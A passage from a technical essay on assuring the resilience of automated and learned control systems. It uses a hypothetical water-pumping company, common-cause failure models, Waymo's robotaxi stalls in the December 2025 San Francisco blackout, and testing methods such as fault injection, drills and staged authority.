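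The paper makes a conceptual argument. It gives no data on how common fictional fallbacks are and sets no thresholds for staffing or practice. At the pumping site, some of these thresholds can be derived from the water balance and the working week.

| Condition | What the assessor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Asks the night shift which reading would make them send a technician | Nobody can name one, or they need a manager's permission first |
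| Staffing | Calls out the technician on duty without warning, once at night and once on a public holiday | Hand pumping starts after the 85 minutes that the plan assumes |
| Hand control | Watches a technician run the pumps through a whole peak, starting with a full tank and without the learned controller's forecasts | The tank falls by more than 1,200 cubic metres with demand inside the operating envelope |
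| Diagnosis | Shows a false tank level on a training simulator | The technician does not compare it with the second sensor or the tank itself |
| Equipment | Repeats the call-out without the plant network or mobile phones | The local control panel or the radio does not work |
| Endurance | Compares the rota with the 168 hours in a week | There are too few trained people to keep one at the pumps throughout |

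The endurance check may be the hardest to pass. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so staffing all 50 sites would take 210. A company with 20 trained technicians could run four sites by hand for a week. It should therefore claim a human fallback for single-site failures but not for an update that disables every site at once.

The exercises should be frequent and mostly unannounced. By the failure-free testing rule, 29 successful takeovers in a row support a success rate of at least 90 per cent. The company already runs 600 backup trials a year. If it turned 80 into takeover exercises, each of its 20 technicians would get one every three months, and it could reach 29 in under five months. Since the pilots of 1971 had lost skills after four months, a three-month interval is a reasonable starting point, though no study has established it for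 waterworks. The faults should also vary, or the technicians may learn to handle only the one they expect.

### Keeping a person in the loop

One argument for human control is that a person may know about something no sensor reports, such as a contractor digging near the main or a festival that has doubled the town's population. Because written procedures cannot cover everything, plants rely on operators to fill the gaps, as Bainbridge notes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, yet training, procedures and automation would hardly work without people's ability to adapt.

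A person can also provide an independent check. At the pumping site, a technician can look into the tank instead of relying on the shared level sensor. The check helps only if something prompts the technician to look, and the altimeter test suggests that people do not always cross-check even when they suspect a fault.

Accountability is another reason to require human approval. A person asked to approve an action can refuse it, or explain it and answer for it, and some laws require human oversight. But holding a person responsible is fair only if they had the time and knowledge to decide differently. If an operator approves hundreds of plans a day without being able to judge them, their approval mainly lets the company blame them when something goes wrong.

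Keeping people in control also helps to some extent to preserve their ability to exercise it, because people who make decisions regularly stay able to make them. A company that gives up human control may struggle to restore it, since training replacements is harder once the experts have left.

The case against relying on a person is also strong. People are too slow for failures such as a grid's sudden loss of generation. A human check can add workload without improving the result. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. People can also trust machines too much or too little. Some follow a faulty instrument, while operators at one automated plant Bainbridge knew switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

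Manual capability costs money as well. American utilities are preparing to run the grid without its digital layer, and Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* describes plans to preserve old hand-operated equipment for this purpose. One security specialist told E&E News that pursuing manual control at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward". Marty Edwards, a US official, took a middle view, saying that manual control is easier for a utility whose staff work in one small region than for one spread over several states. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far a utility's staff have to travel and what else the utility could buy with the money.

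Bainbridge's rule depends first on how much time there is to respond. If a failure does harm within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the harm is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If the process can be left for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, manual action is possible. In cases between these two, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised intensively on a realistic simulator.

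Even with enough time, a person should make a decision only when it is infrequent, waiting does little harm, and the person has information that the controller lacks. Returning a site from the backup to the learned controller meets all three conditions. The company should leave the pump speed, which is set every minute and meets none of them, to software with an automatic backup.

A failed backup is the difficult case because the tank may allow time for a manual takeover, but hardly anyone has practised one. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. One hour in eight would keep them in practice, but it would give up about an eighth of whatever the learned controller saves and require somebody at each site. Quarterly exercises would cost far less but probably preserve less skill. If the company will not pay for either, it should leave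 the technician out of its assurance case and spend the money on a second automatic backup or a larger tank.

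## What happens when many systems fall back at once?

The water company's 20 technicians could run four sites by hand for a week, but a single bad update could disable all 50 sites. A fallback that works for one system can fail for many when one cause disables the main systems and their backups together. It can also fail when the systems all fall back correctly onto something they share, such as a team of operators, a road or a power grid, and together overload it.

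### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components or sites from one shared cause. The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, is the simplest way to calculate its effect. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each channel's failures come from causes that disable every channel at once, and that the rest occur independently. If each of two channels fails with probability *p* when needed, then

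P(both fail) = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

Suppose each channel fails 1 time in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 10.1 |
| 100% | 100 |

If two channels are fully independent, both fail about once in a million demands. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, both fail about 50 times in a million. A third channel of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it too. It is more useful to reduce *β*, the fraction of failures that are shared, for example by giving the channels separate power supplies and different sensors.

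Estimating *β* is difficult. A checklist in IEC 61508 scores features such as physical separation and diversity of design, and gives values between about 0.5 and 10 per cent. These values are reasonable for relays and valves but far too low for two copies of one program that receive the same input, because a fault that stops one copy will normally stop the other.

On 28 August 2023, flight-planning software at the British air traffic control company NATS received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two places with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy. The software could not process the route and shut itself down to avoid sending controllers wrong data. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. NATS had four hours of stored flight data, but an engineer took about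 an hour and a half to reach the site, and the repair took longer than the time left. Controllers kept aircraft safe by restricting traffic, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

By then, the software had processed more than 15 million flight plans. Under the failure-free testing rule, this record could have supported a failure rate of one in 5 million plans. It could not support any claim that the backup would work when the main system failed, because this kind of fault made both fail (*β* = 1).

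The model also applies to whole sites. Suppose each of the water company's learned controllers fails once in 12,000 hours and 5 per cent of those failures are shared. Some site then fails about every ten days, and all 50 fail together about every 27 years. If half the failures are shared, all 50 fail together more than once every three years on average. Each site's record looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the records of individual sites cannot tell which case applies.

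Running more sites does not reveal a fault any sooner if the fault, like the counter that returns to zero, would stop them all in the same minute. The eight-month trial provided only 6,000 hours of evidence about such faults, enough to support a claim of at most one such event every 12 weeks. To support a claim of at most one every ten years, the company would need 30 years without one.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared failure reaches every channel, when real events often reach only some of them. It also does not cover what happens after the failure, when the systems compete for help.

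### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car requests confirmation from a remote human assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding.

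Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above usual and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still off.

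The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, almost two per vehicle. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo does not give the number of confirmation requests or the length of the delays. The local agency SFCTA later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

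Most of the requests were answered. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not changed the procedure to suit a much larger fleet.

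City officials described more serious effects. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the emergency services as well, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The fire department's records identify three cases of interference:

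- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it for the units behind them.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city had sent the company electronic messages to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

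Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. The city's count is incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. But the city had no records designed to separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, and it did not claim to know the cars' overall effect on emergency response.

The two accounts also differ on when the trouble ended. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Waymo's chief executive told the mayor at 8:24 p.m. that her teams had cleared the locations he had sent before 7. Both may be right, because people may have reported cars late or reported different ones. Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not remove the cars from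 the road.

A shortage of assistants does not explain the substation incident well, because the incident happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. It better explains the later delays. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. They spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge that had delayed its remote assistants. The hotline was supposed to help when a car could not resolve its own problem, but the cause that stranded the cars also overloaded the hotline.

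### How a small shortage of assistants strands many cars

Waymo at first declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It disclosed some figures three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or what its ratio of remote staff to vehicles was. Outsiders need both figures to work out whether the same thing could happen again.

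Suppose, for example, that 400 cars are driving through a blackout. Each needs help after every 20 minutes of driving, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer a request. The cars send about 20 requests a minute, which ten assistants can handle if the requests arrive evenly. Eight assistants can answer only 16 a minute, so a backlog builds up. It eventually levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. 80 cars are then stationary at any moment, and each request takes five minutes, including the wait.

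If the streets are so chaotic that each answer takes 45 seconds, the eight assistants can answer fewer than 11 requests a minute. About 187 cars are then stopped, and each request takes over 17 minutes, including the wait. These stopped cars make the streets more chaotic.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can lengthen delays further. He saw robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that night. If an assistant helps the car at the back first, that car still can't move, but a system that treats every car as independent may assign requests in that order. Smith calls this explanation speculative, and Waymo has confirmed only the backlog.

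One remedy is spare capacity. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Extra staff would help only if they could start within minutes and did not depend on the same building, network or software as the first team.

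Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. It now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dead traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

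This remedy is better than hiring because it still works as the fleet grows. But it removes a check that the company once thought prudent, so it needs evidence that the cars judge such intersections well on their own. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence. Even if the cars had made all of them without an assistant's help and without a dangerous failure, they would support a claim of at most one dangerous failure in about 2,300 crossings. The remedy also relies on a working data connection to the cars. Smith notes that if the outage had cut wireless communications, remote assistance could not have reached them.

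### The proceeding and the new rules

San Francisco asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority. Under the city's proposal, companies would write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies, share data on stoppages and test the plans in joint exercises. They would update the plans whenever a fleet or its service area grew. In its answers to the commission's questions, Waymo said the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for this proceeding to address.

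So far the California Public Utilities Commission has taken up other matters. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, airports, purpose-built vehicles and disclosure of operating areas. The proposal takes effect only if the commissioners approve it, and the proceeding remains open.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted sooner. Its rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and, when officials close an area, to send their cars an order to leave within two minutes. The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, and a car boxed in by other cars may be unable to leave.

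The department can also limit the size of a fleet. It had no formal power to do so in 2023, when Waymo's competitor Cruise agreed to halve its fleet after a series of disruptions, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A smaller fleet sends fewer requests in an emergency, but the limit helps only if the company keeps the same number of assistants.

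Companies must now report each "immobilization" and state whether several of their vehicles stopped at the same time, which should make common-cause failures easier to find. However, the definition covers only cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away. More than 96 per cent of the long stops in the blackout ended when the car drove on by itself. In a similar blackout, companies would therefore report about 60 stops and omit some 1,500, including many caused by an overloaded team of assistants. The commission's own measure, a stop of at least two minutes, would include them.

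### Wuhan and later incidents

Robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan also stopped together on 31 March 2026. A software fault, a lost data connection and a shortage of remote assistants would look much the same to bystanders, but they call for different remedies. A second mobile network, for example, would not help cars with a software fault. The event is further evidence that a fleet can stop all at once, but it does not show which safeguard was missing unless investigators establish the technical cause.

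San Francisco had more trouble on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars contributed to gridlock as over 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. The mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides for emergency workers had reportedly "not work[ed] as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). There was no citywide blackout that day, so a software update for handling dark traffic lights could not have prevented the gridlock. Preparing only for the previous cause leaves a company unprepared for a different one, but a plan for 200 stationary cars, whatever the reason, would have applied on both dates.

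A fleet can also fail together without overloading anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101, probably because all three had the same software and met the same layout of cones and signs. Three human drivers might have made the same mistake, but they would have been less likely to make it for the same reason. Waymo also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over a software issue that led some to drive into standing water.

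### Data centres in Virginia

Fallbacks can endanger a shared network even when each one succeeds. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip six times in 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) found that about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load had left the grid almost at once.

The data centres' own equipment had switched them to batteries and generators to protect the computers; no operator had disconnected them. Some of this equipment counted voltage dips and, after three within a minute, stayed on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The rule is sensible for one building, but many buildings had similar rules and were exposed to the same dips, so they disconnected from the grid together.

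Grid operators mostly prepare for the sudden loss of a power station, which makes the frequency fall. In this event they lost demand instead, so the frequency and the voltage rose. The changes were small enough for the grid to remain stable, and operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment. NERC treated the event as a warning because data centres are growing and a larger loss would be harder to control.

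Reconnection needs as much care as it did after the British power cut of 2019. If 1,500 megawatts of load returned to the earlier example grid in the same second, the frequency would start to fall at about 0.19 hertz per second. Owners therefore have to reconnect in stages, even though each building is ready to reconnect by itself.

### The queue at the water company

The water company would have had Waymo's problem if it had chosen a different fallback. Suppose a learned controller stops the pumps in unfamiliar conditions and waits for an operator to approve a plan. Two operators are on duty, each approval takes 12 minutes, and every tank holds 90 minutes of water above the fire reserve at average demand.

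A single site has 78 minutes to spare. When a faulty weather feed reaches all 50 sites, every controller sends an approval request in the same minute. Each operator can finish seven sites in 84 minutes, so only 14 sites are pumping again in time. The other 36 begin to use their fire reserve.

The reserve lasts another hour. By then the operators have restarted 24 sites, and the other 26 run dry. The last two sites wait five hours for approval, and their tanks are empty for half of that time.

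In general, *c* operators who each need *s* minutes per site can restart

*c* × ⌊*T*/*s*⌋

sites within *T* minutes, where the brackets mean rounding down. To save all 50 sites, the company could have eight operators on duty, cut each approval to 3.6 minutes, or keep every tank full, since a full tank lasts exactly the five hours that two operators need. All three are expensive or unrealistic. Eight operators would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day, and an approval that takes under four minutes might not be much of a check.

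Operators could also approve one plan for a group of similar sites, much as Waymo now marks a whole region as blacked out. With groups of four, the 50 sites need only 13 approvals, which two operators can finish in 84 minutes. But a mistake in one approval would then affect every site in the group, creating a new common cause of failure.

When some tanks will run out sooner than others, the operators should turn first to the site with the least time left among those they can still save. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend 12 minutes on a full tank while a nearly empty one runs out.

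The company's actual design avoids the queue because each site has a backup controller that starts without approval. The company should still watch for several sites falling back together. If sites normally fail ten days apart and three fail within ten minutes, the failures probably share a cause, and the company should stop any update in progress before it reaches other sites.

### Whether a mixed fleet is safer

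A company can limit how many sites a shared fault affects by using different controllers. Suppose the water company divides its sites into four groups of 12 or 13 and gives each group a controller from a different supplier. Under the approval scheme, two operators could restart any one group in time.

With this protection, the company faces more frequent incidents that it can manage instead of a rare disaster. If each controller fails as often as before and 5 per cent of its failures are shared within its group, some group fails as a whole about every seven years, compared with every 27 years for the entire fleet. The company also has to test four systems, and a month's running gives each model only about 9,100 hours of evidence, enough to support a rate of one failure in about 3,000 hours instead of 12,000.

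Differences between suppliers may also be smaller than they look. Controllers that learned from the same demand records may all misjudge demand on the same holiday. Different software will not help if every site receives the same wrong weather forecast, or if a heatwave raises demand everywhere.

Systems with different fallback behaviors can also interact badly. If half the sites respond to a low-pressure warning by pumping harder and the other half by pumping less, the first half may take water that the second half will need an hour later. Tests of each controller alone would not reveal this, so somebody has to test them together.

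Releasing updates in stages gives some of the same protection more cheaply. If the company never updates more than 14 sites at a time and waits between batches, two operators can cope with a bad update. But the wait has to be long enough for the fault to appear. A fault that depends on the date will stay hidden in every batch and then appear at every site on the same day.

### What a fleet-level claim must add

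The claim for a single pumping site assumes that everything outside the site is working. For a fleet, some of those assumptions concern things all the sites use at once, and the company has to make each of these assumptions a separate claim.

The water source, for example, may not be able to supply every backup at once. After a fleet-wide failure, 50 backups would together draw 60,000 cubic metres an hour. If one treatment works supplies all the sites and can deliver only 55,000, each backup gets 1,100 instead of 1,200. A tank that starts the peak with 3,000 cubic metres then falls to 1,133, which still protects the fire reserve. But it refills at only 100 cubic metres an hour and takes almost 22 hours from the fault to return to 3,000. A site that fell back alone would recover within the promised 12 hours, but when all 50 fall back together they miss it, even with every backup working as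 designed.

Small probabilities also add up across a fleet. If each backup fails on 1 start in 100, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one backup in a fleet of 50 will fail to start, and a 9 per cent chance that two or more will. These figures assume that the backups fail independently. If 5 per cent of each backup's failures come from a cause that stops all of them, there is also a 1 in 2,000 chance that none will start. No affordable number of technicians could cover that case, so the company has to reduce the chance further or say openly that the claim excludes it.

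A fleet-level claim for the water company might read:

If one cause disables the learned controllers at any number of the company's 50 sites, the backups will start without waiting for a person. In at least 98 per cent of such events, no more than two sites will use any of their fire reserve, and all the other tanks will be back to 3,000 cubic metres within 12 hours. Sites will return to the learned controller in batches, starting with a single site. This assurance applies as long as each site stays within its operating envelope, the treatment works can deliver 60,000 cubic metres an hour, the backups need no shared network to start, and the company adds no sites.

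The claim for one site was that all customers would get water. The fleet-level claim allows for up to two sites falling short, because a claim of no failures in 50 starts would probably be false before long. The 98 per cent figure follows from the failure rate of the backups, so it is only as reliable as the evidence for that rate, which would come from 299 unannounced starts.

The number of systems is easy to overlook, but it has to be part of the operating envelope because a growing fleet can invalidate an assurance case even when nobody changes the software. Waymo's confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages with a smaller fleet, and adding cars did not make any single car worse at crossing an intersection with its traffic lights out.

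The claim should also cover the burden on other people. Waymo's figures describe what happened to its cars, but the blocked ambulances and the dispatchers on hold appear in the city's figures. For the water company, the burden would be measured by the number of calls to the emergency services and the number of fire engines that arrive at hydrants with no pressure. A company's own logs will not show these effects, so it needs to agree with the local services beforehand what each of them will record.

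Finally, the company needs evidence about the fleet as a whole. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A company can test parts of its response without an earthquake. The water company could send 50 simulated alarms to its control room without warning and time the answers. With every tank full, it could start all the backups in the same minute and check whether the treatment works can keep up. It could then repeat the exercise with the mobile network unavailable, since an earthquake may well disable the network.

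## What evidence can support a claim of resilience?

Exercises like these produce readings of tank levels, pump flows and call times, but these are evidence only if someone has defined success beforehand. The company has to choose what to measure, which disturbances to test and how to test them. It then has to judge how far a test result applies to a real fault.

### The resilience curve

A resilience curve plots the level of service over time, from just before a disturbance until recovery. Mentges and colleagues prefer the term "performance curve" because the vertical axis shows performance, not resilience. The original form is the resilience triangle, in which service drops at once and then climbs steadily back. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that service may instead fall gradually and stay low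 before repairs begin, so that the curve forms a trapezoid.

*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the measures drawn from the resilience curve into four kinds. Measures of magnitude include the depth of loss, or how far service falls. Measures of duration include recovery time, from the lowest point to full or partial restoration. Rates describe how quickly service falls or returns. The fourth kind combines depth and time to give the total service lost, which is the area between the actual curve and the normal level.

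Suppose a town's water service falls to 60 per cent for two hours and then recovers steadily over four. The loss is

0.4 × 2 + ½ × 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 service-hours,

where one service-hour is an hour of full service. Very different events can have the same score.

| Event | Lowest service | Time to full recovery | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial loss, slow recovery | 60% | 6 hours | 1.6 service-hours |
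| Total outage | 0% | 1.6 hours | 1.6 service-hours |
| Slight shortage all day | 93% | 24 hours | 1.6 service-hours |

A hospital might manage for six hours on reduced supply but not for 1.6 hours on none. A factory whose machines stop at low pressure would be better off with the 1.6-hour outage. A single score can't support a claim of resilience because it doesn't show which of these customers the company has protected. The pumping claim avoids this problem by setting separate limits for the service level and the recovery time.

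Some analysts divide the area under the actual curve by the area under the expected one. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) includes this ratio among its metrics. The first event in the table scores 73 per cent over six hours but 93 per cent over a full day, so the ratio means little unless the analyst states the period.

The evidence also depends on which service is measured. If the learned controller fails at the start of the peak, the curve for water delivered stays at 100 per cent, while the water above the fire reserve falls from 2,000 cubic metres to 400. The company should plot both, since the first curve does not show how close the site came to drawing on its fire reserve. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (2020) similarly draws two curves for each event in an electricity company's outage records,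 one for failed components and one for customers without power.

*Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) explains that a resilience curve shows how well a system kept working during one particular disruption. A flat curve after a mild fault is therefore weak evidence that the system would keep working through a severe one.

### Recovery that does not last

Service can return before the network has stabilised. In *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks*, Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu (2026) simulated 192 pump outages, each lasting four or twelve hours, in two standard test networks and compared each with an identical run without an outage. Water delivery recovered in every case, but pressure returned to within half a metre of the comparison run and stayed there for the rest of the simulation in only 103. In another 65, pressure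 stayed within that range for at least an hour and then drifted out again.

Half a metre is a strict limit when the required pressure is 20 metres. A pump that restarts an hour later can cause a larger difference without any customer noticing, so many of these relapses were probably harmless. The experiment is more useful for showing how the choice of measure affects the ranking of responses.

| Response | Average unmet demand, smaller network, 12-hour outage | Lasting pressure recovery, both networks |
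|---|---|---|
| None | 819 cubic metres | 28 of 48 |
| Demand cut by 8% | 732 cubic metres | 19 of 48 |
| Outage halved | 68 cubic metres | 34 of 48 |
| Both | 0 cubic metres | 22 of 48 |

Doing both is best by the first measure and second worst by the other. A company that chose its measure after seeing the results could make almost any of these responses look good.

The simulations covered 48 hours, and in 74 cases pressure was still outside the limit at the end. The pumping company should likewise keep recording for a day or two after the tank is back to 3,000 cubic metres, since the next peak may draw it down again.

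### Choosing the disturbances

A useful test set covers equipment faults, extreme weather, lost communications, false sensor data, deliberate attack, and combinations of these. At the pumping site, examples would be a stopped pump, a heatwave, a dead network link, a level sensor stuck at 4,000 cubic metres, and an intruder who changes the relay's setting. Engineers can base the size of each disturbance on past records and physical limits. They should also include disturbances beyond the operating envelope, such as a peak of 1,800 cubic metres an hour, to learn how badly the site fails.

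Attacks need separate treatment from faults such as a worn bearing because an attacker can choose the worst moment. They are also a practical concern for waterworks. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran compromised a controller that regulated water pressure for the municipal authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, forcing operators to switch to manual control, according to *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025).

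Researchers have also staged attacks on SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for experiments. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes an eleven-day continuous run, with seven days of normal operation and 36 attacks over the other four. In one attack, the attackers falsified a level reading to make a tank overflow. The pumping claim deals only with pump speeds that are too low, so it would not cover that attack.

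Real disturbances often occur together. A storm can break power lines and radio links in the same hour. Yet *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), a review, finds that researchers have validated distributed grid controllers only for limited communication delays. The controllers' coordination guarantees no longer hold when physical damage and lost communications coincide.

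Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu measured the effect of such combinations by subtracting the extra loss an outage caused in an unstressed network from the extra loss it caused in one already under stress. A positive result means that the two disturbances together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For twelve-hour outages in the smaller network, the average was 35 cubic metres, but individual results ranged from −526 to +602. The effect of a combination is therefore hard to predict from tests of each disturbance alone.

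One reason, seen at the pumping site, is that harm begins only when the tank level crosses a threshold. The site barely keeps its fire reserve with a peak of 1,733 cubic metres an hour, or if the monitor takes 25 minutes instead of five to detect the fault. If both happen, the tank falls by about 2,400 cubic metres and the site uses 400 of the reserve. The effects on the tank level add up, but neither change alone uses any of the reserve.

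Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twelve disturbances form 66 pairs, and testing each pair at every hour of the day and from five tank levels takes 7,920 runs. One computer could finish them in a week at the simulation speed assumed earlier, with each run covering 12 hours. Live tests would take 152 years at one a week. Engineers therefore have to search widely in simulation and test a small selection on real equipment.

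### Fault injection and hardware in the loop

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault in a simulation, in the control software or on the equipment itself, and record the response. The test shows whether a known fault triggers the intended response, and how quickly. It does not show how often the fault will occur, or how the system would respond to faults that nobody thought to inject.

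Engineers must also check that the fault happened. In early versions of their simulation, Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu found that the network's ordinary low-tank rule could restart the pump they had meant to disable, which an analyst who didn't check would have recorded as an excellent recovery. They later confirmed from pump status and flow that the pump had stayed off in all 192 cases.

A related test measures how well a controller performs when its assumptions are wrong. In *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers varied the severity of equipment wear by up to 30 per cent either way without retraining the controller. Its average error rose by at most 3 per cent under these conditions, compared with 12 per cent for a conventional controller. This is good evidence of tolerance within that range, but a claim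 of resilience also needs evidence that real wear stays inside it.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real control equipment to a simulated process. The company could wire its actual relay to a computer that imitates the tank, then freeze the level signal or cut the connection. The test can reveal slow electronics, wrong wiring and incompatible message formats that a pure simulation would miss. It cannot show that the pumps will start or that the main will withstand the pressure.

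*Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) uses this method to study false-data attacks. A real-time simulator models a grid with ten generators and exchanges measurements through the industry's standard protocol. The method's main drawback is that it is slow, because real equipment runs in real time. All 7,920 pumping runs would take almost 11 years on one test bench.

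### Adversarial search

Engineers can have a program search for the most harmful disturbance instead of drawing disturbances at random. Suppose a technician has mistakenly set the pumping site's relay to 2,200 cubic metres. A switch at that level endangers the fire reserve only if it occurs between an hour and a half before the peak and 45 minutes into it. Ten tests at random times would all miss this window 37 per cent of the time. A search that keeps moving the test towards lower tank levels would soon find the window.

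A controller that has withstood a weak search for harmful inputs may still fail under a better one. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tested two methods of falsifying the readings that a learned voltage controller received in a simulated network. One method made a single calculated change to the readings, while the other refined its change over several steps. The second method lowered the controller's estimate of its own future performance more effectively, with changes less than half as large. However, that estimate is only an indirect measure of harm, and the test set contained just three load profiles.

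If a search program finds an attack, this proves that a weakness exists, at least in the simulator. Engineers still have to check that the attack is physically possible. Finding no attack proves much less, since the program may have searched in the wrong place.

### Live drills, shadow operation and staged authority

In a live failure drill, operators disable part of the working system and see whether the service continues. Netflix made the practice well known in computing with a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours. At the pumping site, staff could fill the tank, disconnect the learned controller at the start of the peak and let the relay, the backup and the pumps respond. If the design works, the volume in the tank will fall from 6,000 to 4,400 cubic metres.

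Only the drill tests the entire sequence on real equipment. But a responsible company will hold it with a full tank, in good weather and with technicians nearby, so the result comes from the easiest operating conditions. The company has to use the water balance to extend that result to a tank holding 3,000, and the drill doesn't test how the relay responds to a genuine low level.

Shadow operation, in which the new controller's commands never reach the pumps, carries no such risk. It shows how the controller handles noisy sensors, missing data and unusual days, but not the cumulative effect of its commands. For example, if the new controller would pump 50 cubic metres an hour less into a tank than the old one, the difference in any minute is under one cubic metre, but after 12 hours the tank would hold 600 cubic metres less. Engineers can estimate that effect with a simulation, but the evidence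 then depends on the simulator again.

With staged authority, the controller gains control in steps, as Yokogawa's software did at Yokkaichi. The pumping company might limit its controller to commands within 10 per cent of the conventional rule's. If that rule is holding the tank level steady at average demand, the controller's worst commands would lower the volume by at most 100 cubic metres an hour. A tank holding 3,500 cubic metres would then take at least five hours to fall to 3,000.

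This limits the harm while the company collects real evidence. But a controller confined to 10 per cent cannot switch the pumps off to wait for cheap electricity, so months of success at that stage are no evidence of how it would use that freedom. Each increase in authority therefore needs its own evidence, and the company should write down beforehand which results would make it return to the previous level.

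### The grid-control competitions

The largest public tests of autonomous grid control are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE and partners run in simulation. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which attracted over 300 participants. In its robustness track, software controlled a grid for 24 separate weeks while an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. Doing nothing scored 0, and keeping everyone supplied all week scored 80.

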